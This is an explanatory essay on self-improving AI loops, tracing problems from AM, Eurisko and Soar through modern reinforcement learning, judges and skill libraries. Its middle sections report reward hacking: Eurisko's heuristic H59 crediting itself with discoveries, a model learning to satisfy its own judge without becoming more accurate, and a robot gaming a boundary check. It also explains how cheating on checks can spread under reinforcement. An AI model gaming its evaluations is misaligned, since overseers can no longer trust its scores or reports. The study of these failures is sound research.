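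*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 and exploded under later versions of the training. High entropy therefore doesn't prove that exploration is useful. An agent that invents product details is trying new things, but only in the way AM did when it randomly changed half a page of Lisp.

### Loops that write their own problems

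If a model's training problems become too easy, an obvious response is to have it write harder ones. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two systems from 2025, do this without human-written training problems. In both, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts each one several times. The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always gets right.

Absolute Zero's problems are about short Python programs. The solver must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Running the code provides the correct answer. If the solver succeeds with frequency p, the proposer's reward is 1 − p, or 0 when p is 0. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver solves only rarely.

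R-Zero has no code to run, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If p is the share of attempts that agree with that answer, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for problems that resemble each other.

| p | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Proposer's reward in R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
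| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The solver can learn the most from problems of medium difficulty, because a reward that is either 0 or 1 has the highest variance when the solver succeeds half the time. The variance is p(1 − p), where p is the solver's probability of success.

But controlling the difficulty of problems doesn't ensure that they vary. A proposer could keep the solver at 50% indefinitely by asking it to multiply longer and longer numbers, and the solver would learn little except multiplication. Lenat noted a related risk in AM, which could endlessly propose similar conjectures, such as the entries of the multiplication table. Entropy collapse can also affect the proposer, since it is a trained model. Types of problems that earn rewards become more common, and other types disappear. R-Zero's penalty for similar problems discourages this within a batch but doesn't guarantee that the next batch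 will cover anything new.

R-Zero improved over its first few rounds, but its scores fell when the loop ran longer. Its majority-vote answers also became less accurate as the problems got harder, so the decline can't be attributed to loss of variety alone.

A loop that trains on its own outputs can also suffer model collapse, even without rewards. Each generation loses some of the rarer material the previous one could produce. If each model learns only from 100 outputs of the previous one, a method that the first model uses 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from those outputs, which leaves the next model no example to learn from. Variation in numerical data shrinks too. If each generation fits a bell curve to 100 samples from the previous one's curve, the variance falls by 1% per generation on average, leaving about 37% after 100 generations. Keeping the original data in every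 training set prevents this kind of loss because rare examples remain available.

Chen, Wang and Qu attribute both model collapse and loss of diversity to weak checks on what a loop produces. Better checks stop errors from accumulating, but the range of strategies in Yu, Li and Wu's experiment still shrank even though the training problems had known answers. A correctness check only removes wrong solutions from the training data, so it can't restore correct ones that the model no longer produces.

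### Where the comparison with AM holds

AM and a collapsed language model both exhaust the candidates they are likely to propose while most of the search space remains unexplored. AM chose what to try next using its heuristics and agenda, while a language model samples from its probabilities. Both need a rule that stops them from repeating what has just worked. Lenat's rule against regular patterns served this purpose in AM, and entropy control has a similar role in RLVR.

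However, AM and language models run out of new ideas for different reasons. AM's heuristics were written for sets, and they stayed the same as its concepts moved away from sets. A language model's proposals narrow because it learns too much from its early successes during training, which can happen even if the problems stay the same.

A model whose outputs have narrowed is easier to restore than AM was. AM advanced only one level when it was given new material in geometry, because its heuristics did not adapt to the subject. A narrowed model can adapt to new problems if it solves some of them, and a change in sampling can bring back alternatives to which it still assigns a reasonable probability.

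Models do not always recover on their own, though. In one of Yu, Li and Wu's runs, a 7-billion-parameter model began writing until it hit the length limit, and its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Nearly every answer was then wrong, so training had almost nothing to reward and the model did not recover. People can still go back to an earlier copy of the weights and train it differently. Restarting AM would mostly have led it back to numbers and primes, because it would have had the same heuristics.

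## How a loop judges what counts as an improvement

AM and a collapsed language model both run short of good candidates. A loop must also recognize good candidates, because it keeps or discards each change according to a score. If nothing outside the system corrects the score, a change can raise it either by improving the system or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A loop that selects for high scores will find whichever is easier. The diagnosis of ungrounded evaluation describes this problem. AM rated its ideas by rules it could not check, and Eurisko used numbers its own heuristics could alter.

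### AM's measures of interest

Every concept in AM had a worth between 0 and 1,000. Lenat chose the worths of the 115 starting concepts, and AM's heuristics set the worths of new concepts and revised all of them as the program ran. These numbers helped determine what AM did next. Each task on the agenda combined an act, a slot and a concept, as in "check the examples of primes", and came with one or more reasons. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, gives the formula for a task's priority:

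priority = (√(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1,000) × (0.2A + 0.3S + 0.5C),

where the R's are the ratings of the reasons, and A, S and C are the worths of the act, the slot and the concept. AM capped the first factor at 1. In Lenat's example, four reasons with ratings of 200, 300, 200 and 500 give a first factor of 0.648. The three worths are 100, 700 and 800, so the second factor is 630 and the priority is 408.

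Each heuristic in AM rated its own reasons with a small formula that Lenat had written by hand. For example, AM tested 244 random pairs of lists for equality and found only two equal pairs. The heuristic for rarely satisfied tests multiplied the ratio of failures to successes by three, so the reason for loosening this test got a rating of 3 × 242/2 = 363. Loosening it led AM to numbers. AM's ratings therefore rested partly on evidence about lists, but the program had no way to check whether a rarely satisfied test is worth loosening, or how much weight that reason should get.

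Lenat called the priority formula an ad hoc guess and left it alone because it worked. To find out how much the worths mattered, he reset the worth of every starting concept to 200. AM made much the same major discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. By the end, many worths were close to their values in the original run. When Lenat instead held every worth at 200 permanently, including those of new concepts, the delay grew as the run went on. The worths therefore helped AM choose, and they were stable, but their stability doesn't show that they were right, because the same heuristics produced them both times.

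Many of these heuristics also relied on one another. In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh describe one that rates a concept as interesting if there are interesting conjectures about it, and another that rates a conjecture as interesting if it concerns a very interesting concept. Of the 43 heuristics that assessed a concept's interest, 33 derived it from interest already assigned elsewhere. Some of that interest came from the user. When the user named a concept, AM treated it as interesting and spread that interest to related concepts.

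### The heuristic that credited itself

Eurisko kept two numbers for a concept. "Worth" rated the thing itself, such as how useful energy guns are on a ship, while "MyWorth" rated how useful the program's record of that thing had been to Eurisko. Battles simulated under the rules of the game corrected the Worth of energy guns downward. Their MyWorth, which was based only on Eurisko's own bookkeeping, fell from 500 to 400 because the program had spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons, with little result.

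Heuristics had worths too. H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see what H59 was doing so well. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could also have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Eurisko also made the opposite error when it wrote a heuristic to eliminate all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

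Protected code stops a heuristic from rewriting the rules for credit, but it doesn't ensure that those rules are right. If H59 had instead produced many conjectures of a kind that Eurisko overrated, it would have gained worth without tampering with anything. A modern loop can also keep its check out of the model's reach, but how much that helps depends on what passing the check proves.

### What each kind of check certifies

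Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that loops use, from formal verifiers at the top to a system's self-assessment at the bottom. Test suites, simulators, reward models and model judges fall in between. They call a check a verifier if it is guaranteed to be sound, meaning it never passes a wrong result, and a judge if it is a learned or prompted evaluator without that guarantee. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. A model judge is a language model instructed to grade.

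| Signal | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem states what someone meant, and whether it is worth proving |
| Test suite | The program behaves as expected on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and anything the tests don't measure |
| Simulator | The design works under the simulator's rules | Whether those rules match the world |
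| Reward model | The answer resembles answers that people preferred | Whether people would prefer this one, especially if it is unlike the training examples |
| Model judge | A language model approves of the answer | Any error that the judge tends to miss |
| Self-assessment | The model that wrote the answer finds no fault with it | Whatever the model misunderstood in the first place |

Even the strongest signal can pass a worthless result. A proof checker will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and therefore no counterexamples. A mistake in translating a conjecture into formal language can produce a theorem like this, with conditions that nothing satisfies. Similarly, if the tests for a sorting program check only that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

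Eurisko's space-war game shows the limits of a simulator. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that the program had mostly found loopholes in the rules, with little relevance to real naval design. The simulator was a good check for winning a tournament under those rules, but it would have been a poor one for designing better warships.

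Reward models and model judges can be wrong even about the quality they are supposed to measure. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of 114 studies of self-improvement loops up to October 2026, reviews earlier research on both. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. Training a model for too long against a reward model's scores can lower the quality those scores are meant to measure. In MASS, one of the loops in the census, a single model acted as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Its results improved according to model judges but stayed flat on two benchmarks that ran executable tests.

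Self-assessment has the weakest record. Chen, Wang and Qu describe an influential finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and can make their answers worse by trying. Self-correction works better when the task has explicit requirements, such as a word limit, because the model can check its answer against them.

According to Chen, Wang and Qu, the systems that have improved themselves most generally have signals near the top of the ranking. This is plausible, but it comes from a survey, not a controlled comparison. Mathematics and programming have the best checks, but they also have huge supplies of problems and worked solutions, which would help a loop even without better checks.

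### When the score rises but the work does not improve

In a self-play study by Zhou, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, a model's own judge graded its answers while a separate measurement compared them with a hidden answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at 20% in all three runs. At most 28% of the accepted answers were therefore correct at the start, and at most 21% at the end. The model had learned to satisfy the judge without learning to answer more questions correctly. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so changing the judge would not have solved the problem.

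Wang's robotics study used a stricter judge. The loop accepted a change to the robot's skills only after it had passed replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. Yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The check for whether it had reached something used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

Wang's loop shows a risk of the step-by-step checks that make long searches practical. If a robot always fails at the whole task, a check on the final result gives it nothing to learn from, so checks on partial skills are an obvious substitute. But these checks shorten the search only if passing one means progress toward the whole task. Otherwise, the loop can keep passing checks without getting closer to that goal.

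Results like Zhou's and Wang's appear in 24 of the 114 studies in the census. In these studies, the researchers themselves reported that gains on the signal guiding the loop carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate evaluation. In a loop called R²Flow, for example, most edits accepted on the basis of training reward raised that reward but lowered a verified score on held-out tasks. Most studies did not report both scores in a form that would reveal a difference, so 24 out of 114 should not be read as a failure rate.

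An agent can also pass a check by cheating. Even a low rate of cheating can matter in a loop that reinforces whatever passes. Suppose a model solves a hard problem honestly in 0.1% of attempts and gets past the check by cheating in 0.8%. Eight out of nine rewarded attempts are cheats, so reinforcement learning makes cheating more likely in the next round. Cheating earns a larger share of the reward as problems get harder, unless the check improves too. The heuristic H59 rose to the top of Eurisko in a similar way, because taking credit for a good conjecture was much easier than making one.

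### Judging which research is worth doing

AM had to judge what was worth exploring, which none of the checks in the ranking can determine. Chen, Wang and Qu divide the problem of setting research directions into choosing what is worth evaluating and verifying the results, and their ranking of signals applies only to verification. In a 2026 essay they cite, Anthropic argued that AI systems had become much better at carrying out AI research but were still limited in judging which problems matter.

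The value of a research idea may depend on results that nobody has yet. Colton and colleagues point out that a mathematical discovery program often has to rate a new concept immediately, although how interesting the concept is may become clear only much later. A loop that chooses its own research therefore can't wait for a better check before it decides what to try.

### Where the difficulty is now

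In chess and other games with fixed rules, the rules define what counts as winning, so ungrounded evaluation no longer limits self-play programs like AlphaZero.

In mathematics, proof checkers solve only part of AM's problem. AM could judge a conjecture only by its examples, whereas a loop with a proof checker can reject every claim it fails to prove. But most of AM's bad concepts were pointless rather than false. A proof checker would accept the theorem that 2 is the only even prime, but it couldn't help decide whether the set of even primes deserved further study. The mathematical successes of 2026 largely avoided this difficulty because mathematicians had already chosen the problems.

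Like AM, a loop that writes its own problems needs a measure of what is interesting. Absolute Zero gives its proposer the highest reward for problems the solver rarely solves. This reward is better grounded than AM's worths because it depends on the solver's actual results. But it measures only difficulty, and a hard problem about a Python program may teach the solver nothing useful.

In programming, tests reduce the limit to the extent that they describe what the program should do. A good test suite catches many errors that a model judge would miss, and someone can add a test whenever a new kind of error appears. For robots and other physical systems, most of the difficulty is now in writing the check. Wang's loop could run its tests automatically, but people still had to repair the harness about twice for every skill change the loop accepted.

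In open-ended research, the hard part becomes choosing goals. Even a perfect proof checker would not help a model decide between two research proposals.

### Whether judges will improve along with the models

This verdict may be too pessimistic about model judges. They should improve as other language models do, and recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also mention earlier work in which weak supervisors drew out stronger behaviour from a model under some conditions. A judge therefore doesn't have to be better in every respect than the model it grades.

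But the model under training improves too, and the reward pushes it towards whatever the judge accepts. A judge that passes only 1% of wrong answers may be accurate enough to grade a fixed set of answers. In a loop, though, if those wrong answers have something in common, training can make them much more frequent, and the judge's error rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed. A better judge helps only if its remaining errors are harder for the model to find.

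Judges can improve reliably where researchers have references to compare them with. MedRSI, a medical loop in the census, tests its judge against already decided reference cases and then freezes it. This works for the kinds of judgment the references cover. Where no reference exists, researchers need a separate way to check the claim that a judge has improved.

Pu and colleagues warn that when a loop revises its own criteria, higher scores may reflect only a change in what it measures. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a loop in which the evaluators evolve along with the system, guards against this by checking every change of evaluator against a fixed reference. Its results still depended on who graded them. When the grading panel included the system's own evolved grader, its proof-writing agent scored higher than a human-engineered one. Without that grader, the two were about equal, at 4.03 and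 4.08.

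## The cost of matching learned rules, and whether storing knowledge in weights removes it

A loop can judge its changes correctly and still get worse by keeping too many of them. Steven Minton encountered this "utility problem" in the part of PRODIGY he built to learn control rules, because the program had to test every learned rule at each step of a search.

Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, describes Minton's remedy. PRODIGY first simplified the conditions of each new rule to make them faster to test. It then monitored the rule on further problems to estimate its utility, the average search effort it saved minus the effort of using it. PRODIGY discarded any rule that took more effort than it saved, typically keeping about 20%. With these rules it solved problems two to three times as fast as without learning, and nearly as fast as with hand-written rules. The monitoring was imperfect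 because useless rules could dilute the savings credited to good ones.

The benefit also depended on the domain. Etzioni (1990) showed in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that PRODIGY relied on finding nonrecursive explanations, which don't repeat the same piece of reasoning within themselves. For example, an explanation of how to uncover a block beneath five others repeats one step five times, and a rule derived from it fits only piles of five. The program then needs another rule for piles of six, and matching that rule takes additional time. Etzioni also wrote a program, STATIC, that derived rules by analysing the description of a domain. It performed as well as PRODIGY in every domain Minton had used, so PRODIGY's experience of solving problems had not been essential there.

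### When learning costs more than it saves

Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, worked out when learning starts to do harm. Suppose a program needs C steps to solve a problem before learning, and each step costs Rₒ. Learned rules reduce the number of steps to C′ but add a retrieval cost of ΔR to each one. The total changes from C·Rₒ to C′(Rₒ + ΔR), so learning makes the program slower when

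(C − C′)Rₒ < C′ΔR.

If learning cuts a program's run from 1,000 steps to 100, and each step originally took one unit of computation, the program saves 900 units. Learning therefore reduces total computation only if it adds fewer than 9 units to each of the 100 remaining steps.

Learning can add much more retrieval time without slowing a program down if the program retrieves knowledge only once per problem. Case-based reasoners do this by storing whole solutions, looking up a similar one at the start and then adapting it. Learning slows them down only when (C − C′)Rₒ < ΔR, so in the same example the single retrieval can take up to 900 units. If checking one stored item takes 0.01 units and the program checks them one by one, learning stops saving time at 900 rules for a rule learner and at 90,000 cases for a case-based reasoner. Learning can eventually slow down both, because the time saved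 can never exceed the time the original search took, but the time needed to check a growing library one item at a time has no limit.

The added matching time can come from one rule that is very slow to test or from a great many fast ones, and these two problems have different remedies.

### Rules that cost more than the search they replace

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured how chunking affected eight Soar tasks. In a magic-square puzzle, Soar learned only five chunks, which cut the number of actions by a factor of 6.6. But each action took about 25 times as long, so total matching time quadrupled.

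Such a rule is slow because matching it requires a search. If the rule's conditions describe a path of several steps from the current position, the matcher has to try every combination of connected points that could form that path. If each point leads to four others, there are 64 combinations for three steps and more than a million for ten. Matching a single rule of this kind is NP-hard in the worst case. But the problem was uncommon. Tambe and colleagues knew of only four tasks that had it, out of several dozen in Soar's history.

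One solution is to restrict the language in which Soar describes a task, so that each object can have only one value for each attribute. A point, for example, can't list its four neighbours as values of a single attribute. Each condition in a rule can then match in at most one way, so the work of testing a rule grows only in proportion to its length. However, a task can require many more rules in the restricted language, and the learned rules can become too specific.

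Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, found that the learning procedure had created much of the work of matching learned rules. In one task, Soar had to get from point A to point C on a grid. A control rule made it prefer moving right, so it went straight there. When Soar turned this solution into a new rule, it left out the control rule to make the result more general. The matcher therefore had to consider routes that the original search had never explored.

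Kim and Rosenbloom changed the procedure to keep the control knowledge, merge equivalent partial matches and preserve the structure of the original reasoning. They proved that using a learned rule would then never take more computation than the problem solving it replaced. The new rules were somewhat more specific, but less so than those learned under the restricted language.

### A hundred thousand cheap rules

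Even if each rule takes little effort to match, many rules together can still slow a system down. In 1992, Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell ran a Soar system called Dispatcher on 200 problems about routing messages through an organization, and it learned 10,112 rules. The number of partial matches per decision, the usual measure of matching effort, did not rise. Yet the time per decision rose from 1.28 to 1.75 seconds, and they could not explain why.

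Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, identified a kind of work that this measure misses. Soar used a matching algorithm called Rete, which compiles the conditions of all the rules into one network. Rete stores partial matches, so it processes only the facts that change. Rules that begin with the same conditions share the upper part of the network, but each rule needs its own nodes lower down.

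Suppose many rules require an urgent message and, in a later condition, a recipient in Paris. When a fact about Paris arrives, Rete activates the Paris node of every such rule, even if there is no urgent message. Without an urgent message, these activations can't produce even a partial match, but they still take time, and their number grows with the number of rules.

Doorenbos's improved algorithm, Rete/UL, disconnects a node from one of its inputs while the other is empty. Facts about Paris then reach the Paris nodes only when there is an urgent message. Doorenbos tested both algorithms on seven Soar systems, timing each system on a set of problems before and after it learned more than 100,000 rules.

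| System | Seconds with Rete, before and after learning | Seconds with Rete/UL, before and after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler | 805 → 1,641 | 756 → 175 |
| Dispatcher | 2,330 → 3,253 | 1,950 → 574 |
| Merle | 1,256 → 13,278 | 959 → 624 |
| Sched | 343 → 5,531 | 276 → 214 |
| Radar | 41 → 1,614 | 32 → 153 |
| SCA-Fixed | 55 → 2,678 | 55 → 67 |
| SCA-Random | 57 → 2,254 | 55 → 113 |

With standard Rete, learning slowed down all seven systems, five of them more than tenfold. With Rete/UL, learning made the first four faster. The other three, which learned to improve their classification accuracy rather than to save time, still slowed down, but much less than before. Assembler's purpose was to assemble the same circuit boards again and again, and its test problems came from its training set, so its result is little evidence about new problems.

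Dispatcher's figures agree with Francis and Ram's condition. Learning cut its steps from about 46,600 to 7,800, so it would still run faster overall if the time per step increased by less than about five times the original time. The increase was 7.4 times the original time with Rete and 0.8 times with Rete/UL. With Rete/UL, matching took less time per step after learning, and the increase came from other parts of Soar.

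Symbolic AI had therefore solved much of the match-cost problem by 1995, using a better algorithm without a neural network. A modern loop that avoids match cost improves on PRODIGY's matcher, but not necessarily on the best symbolic matchers.

### A conjecture about every matcher

Doorenbos could not guarantee that Rete/UL would stay fast. SCA-Fixed and SCA-Random used the same format for facts and rules. SCA-Fixed was consistent about which features its rules tested, while SCA-Random chose a different random set for each training example. Matching stayed fast in SCA-Fixed but kept getting slower in SCA-Random as rules accumulated. A designer therefore can't predict matching speed from the rule language alone.

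Doorenbos called a rule language minimally expressive if a rule can test any combination of features. In the simplest such language, a situation is a set W of features, and rule i is a set Aᵢ of features that must all be present. The matcher has to find every i for which Aᵢ is a subset of W. An efficient matcher would do this without an enormous amount of storage, in time that is polynomial in the size of W and of the largest rule and that grows more slowly than the number of rules. Doorenbos conjectured that no matcher can guarantee all of this.

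One obvious method is to check every rule, which takes time proportional to the number of rules. Another is to look up every subset of W in a table. The number of lookups doesn't depend on the number of rules, but a situation with 30 features has more than a billion subsets. However, the conjecture concerns the worst case, and with Rete/UL, matching time did not rise steadily in six of the seven systems.

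### What a forward pass costs

A neural network has no list of rules to match. To produce a token, a language model makes one forward pass through its layers, which in an ordinary network takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, plus some for attention to the earlier text. Training changes the values of the weights but not their number, so a pass takes the same amount of computation whatever the model has learned.

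In Francis and Ram's terms, ΔR is zero, so learning can make the model slower only if C′ is greater than C, which would mean the model now uses more tokens to solve the same problem.

Networks that store knowledge in weights still do a form of matching. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites research showing that some layers work as key-value memories. For every token, such a layer compares its input with a fixed number of patterns, and the strength of each match determines how much of an associated output it adds. A Soar system needs little computation for matching at first and more as it learns, whereas a network makes the full number of comparisons from the start, even with random weights. Learning adds no comparisons because many facts share the same patterns.

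Neural networks solve an easier problem than the one Doorenbos's conjecture covers, so they do not refute it. A rule matcher must find every rule that applies and report no others. A forward pass produces an answer in a fixed time, with no guarantee that all the relevant knowledge in the weights has affected it. Storing knowledge in weights avoids the work of matching each item partly by giving up that guarantee.

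### How much the weights can hold

If a model's size is fixed, the amount it can store is limited. Researchers measure this limit by training a model on random data, which it can only memorize. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048. A token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. If the trained model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), an ideal compression program that uses the model needs −log₂ p(x) bits to encode it. The number of bits the model has memorized is therefore

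704 + log₂ p(x),

or zero if this is negative. If the compression program needs only 104 bits, for example, the model has stored 600. Adding up the stored bits over ever larger datasets shows where the total levels off.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83. Tan and colleagues obtained 3.95 by training all the weights of a small model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower 0.78, but its models had a different task, memorizing random labels, and the figure is the most they stored at the dataset sizes tested, not an upper bound.

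A common test of how many facts a model can store uses biographies of invented people. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which each person amounts to about 47.6 bits, excluding the name. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) summarizes Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models can store about 2 bits of such knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights could hold about 42,000 people. *Linger and Lose* (2026) reports 2.5 to 3.3 bits per weight, using a method like that of Morris and colleagues.

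At 2 to 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 2 to 4 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times that capacity or more, so it could not have memorized all of it. In their experiments, models memorized individual examples until they reached capacity, then stored less about each example and more about general patterns.

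Skills and facts use a model's storage differently. On many reasoning benchmarks, newer models perform as well as much larger old ones, and by one estimate the capability per weight doubles every three and a half months. Li tested models on 1,400 questions about facts that can't be worked out from other knowledge, such as the year a particular journal began. In a comparison of 100 models, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size, and the results clearly ruled out the rate of improvement seen on the reasoning benchmarks. A loop that learns better methods can therefore keep improving a model of fixed size for much longer than a loop that collects facts.

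Storage is also unlikely to limit RLVR in the near future. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. One adapter with 1.15 million weights stored about 2 bits per weight, or 2.3 million bits. Since a reward of 1 or 0 provides at most one bit per attempt, filling this adapter would take at least 2.3 million attempts.

Tan and colleagues also compared an adapter trained by imitating given answers with one trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. At equal accuracy on three-digit addition, the imitation adapter stored about three times as much information about the particular training examples. When the training answers contained random two-digit secrets, the imitation adapter stored 92% of the information in the secrets and the reinforcement learning adapter stored none, because the model hardly ever guessed a secret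 and so never received a reward for one.

### Adding capacity without using all of it

More weights hold more facts, but in an ordinary network they also require more computation for every token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids much of this extra computation by dividing some of its layers into many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts, and the model runs only a few of them. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and runs four, it stores 16 times as many weights as it uses for any one token.

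The unused experts do add to the model's factual knowledge. Among the mixture-of-experts models that Li tested, the total number of weights accounted for 67% of the variation in factual scores, compared with 41% for the number used per token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that these models keep nearly all of their theoretical capacity. But the hardware must hold every expert in memory.

Storing each weight with fewer bits saves memory, but using too few reduces how much knowledge a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing weights to 8 bits hardly affected capacity, whereas reducing them to 4 bits lowered it from 2 bits of knowledge per weight to about 0.7. In the *Linger and Lose* experiments, models with extremely low precision lost most of the facts about individual people but retained the sentence patterns of the biographies.

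Memory layers make access even more selective. Each one has a large table of keys and values, and uses only the few values whose keys are closest to the current input. Designers can avoid comparing the input with every key in a table of a million by building each key from two halves, with 1,000 possibilities for each half. The layer scores the 2,000 half-keys and combines the best first halves with the best second halves. The computation needed for a search then grows roughly with the square root of the table's size.

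Both designs bring back a little computation for retrieval, because the router has to score the experts and the memory layer has to search its keys. They also bring back retrieval errors, because the model can't use a fact if the router doesn't select the expert that stores it.

### Learning slowly and forgetting

Soar could add a chunk after solving a problem once, but storing a fact in a model's weights usually takes far more repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so training on a 50-token biography 1,000 times takes about as much computation as a forward pass over 150,000 tokens. PRODIGY used computation each time it tested a rule. Storing knowledge in weights moves most of that computation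 to training, which makes sense for knowledge that a model will use often but is wasteful for a detail it may use only once.

New knowledge can also damage old knowledge. A chunk could compete with another chunk, but adding it to Soar did not change the other's content. In a network, different facts depend on the same weights. Take the simplest case, a network whose output for an input x is w·x, where w is its list of weights. Training on a new input x₂ with error e changes w by ηe·x₂, where η is the size of the training step. The output for an older input x₁ then changes by

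ηe(x₁·x₂).

The older answer is unaffected only if the two inputs don't overlap, meaning x₁·x₂ is zero. A network with n inputs can hold at most n patterns if no two overlap.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) studied this by training models on new facts one after another and testing them on both old and new ones. Earlier research had found that a model forgets in proportion to how far an update moves it, and that LoRA adapters move it less than training all the weights. In the new experiments, models were better at using a fact in unfamiliar questions when they had learned it from varied examples rather than strict repetition. When a model stopped answering correctly about an older fact, the correct answer sometimes remained more probable than it had been before training, so the weights still contained some of the knowledge even though the model no longer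 used it reliably.

### Changing a single fact

PRODIGY could delete a rule without affecting the others, and it deleted about 80% of its rules. A network has no separate entry for each fact, so knowledge-editing methods calculate a small change to some of the weights that makes the model give a new answer to a particular question. This works well for one edit but becomes dangerous after many.

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) reports the results of 1,000 consecutive edits for five combinations of model and editing method. Three of the edited models scored between 21% and 28% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam on which guessing gives 25%. Yet they gave the new answer for every edited fact, and tests on related facts looked normal. A loop that checked only whether its latest edits had worked would have missed the damage and continued.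 One method, MEMIT, ruined a Mistral model but left a Qwen model with a score of 60.5%, so a method that works on one model may ruin another.

Other experiments found similar damage. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), every method tested got worse over a long series of edits, though at different rates. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that earlier methods deteriorated badly by 4,000 edits, and proposed one designed to do less damage.

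Keeping edits apart from the main weights doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the earliest quarter of a series of edits with the latest quarter. Methods that changed the model's own weights did much better on the latest edits, which is a sign of forgetting. WISE, which stores edits in a side memory, did equally badly on both, more likely because the accumulated edits interfered with one another than because it forgot the early ones.

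A self-improvement loop that stores knowledge in weights avoids match time that grows with each new item, but much of the difficulty moves to training and revision. Minton could measure how much time a single rule saved and how much it took to match, and delete the rule if it slowed the system overall. No comparable procedure works reliably for a single fact in a network. Developers can remove a LoRA adapter or return to an earlier copy of the weights, but they then lose everything the model learned in that adapter or since that copy. An agent that stores its skills as text can delete one and leave the others intact, but it has to find the right skill each time it needs one.

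## Skill libraries and the return of retrieval cost

The best-known early agent with a skill library is Voyager, which plays the building game Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it on the language model GPT-4 and never changed that model's weights. Voyager learns a skill in five steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as making a stone shovel.
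2. It writes a program for the task and runs it in the game. Error messages and notes about missing materials go into the next prompt, and GPT-4 revises the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
3. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the program has completed the task. If it has, the program enters the library.
4. A smaller model describes the program in words, and an embedding model turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
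5. For a new task, the smaller model drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The harness turns this text and the latest feedback from the game into a vector, finds the five programs with the closest descriptions, and puts them in GPT-4's prompt. The new program can call the old ones.

Wang and colleagues then put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. It needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average with its library and 26 to 36 without it. Another agent, AutoGPT, solved none of the four tasks on its own but solved three at least once with Voyager's library. They ran each task only three times.

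Claude Code, Codex and other current agents share a format called Agent Skills. Each skill is a folder containing instructions, a name, a one-line description and sometimes scripts. The prompt lists each skill's name and description, and the agent opens the full instructions when a skill looks relevant. If each entry takes 50 tokens, a library of 32 skills adds 1,600 tokens to the prompt, and a library of 34,000 would add 1.7 million. A large library therefore needs a search engine. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills in the spring of 2026.

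### Fast search and wrong skills

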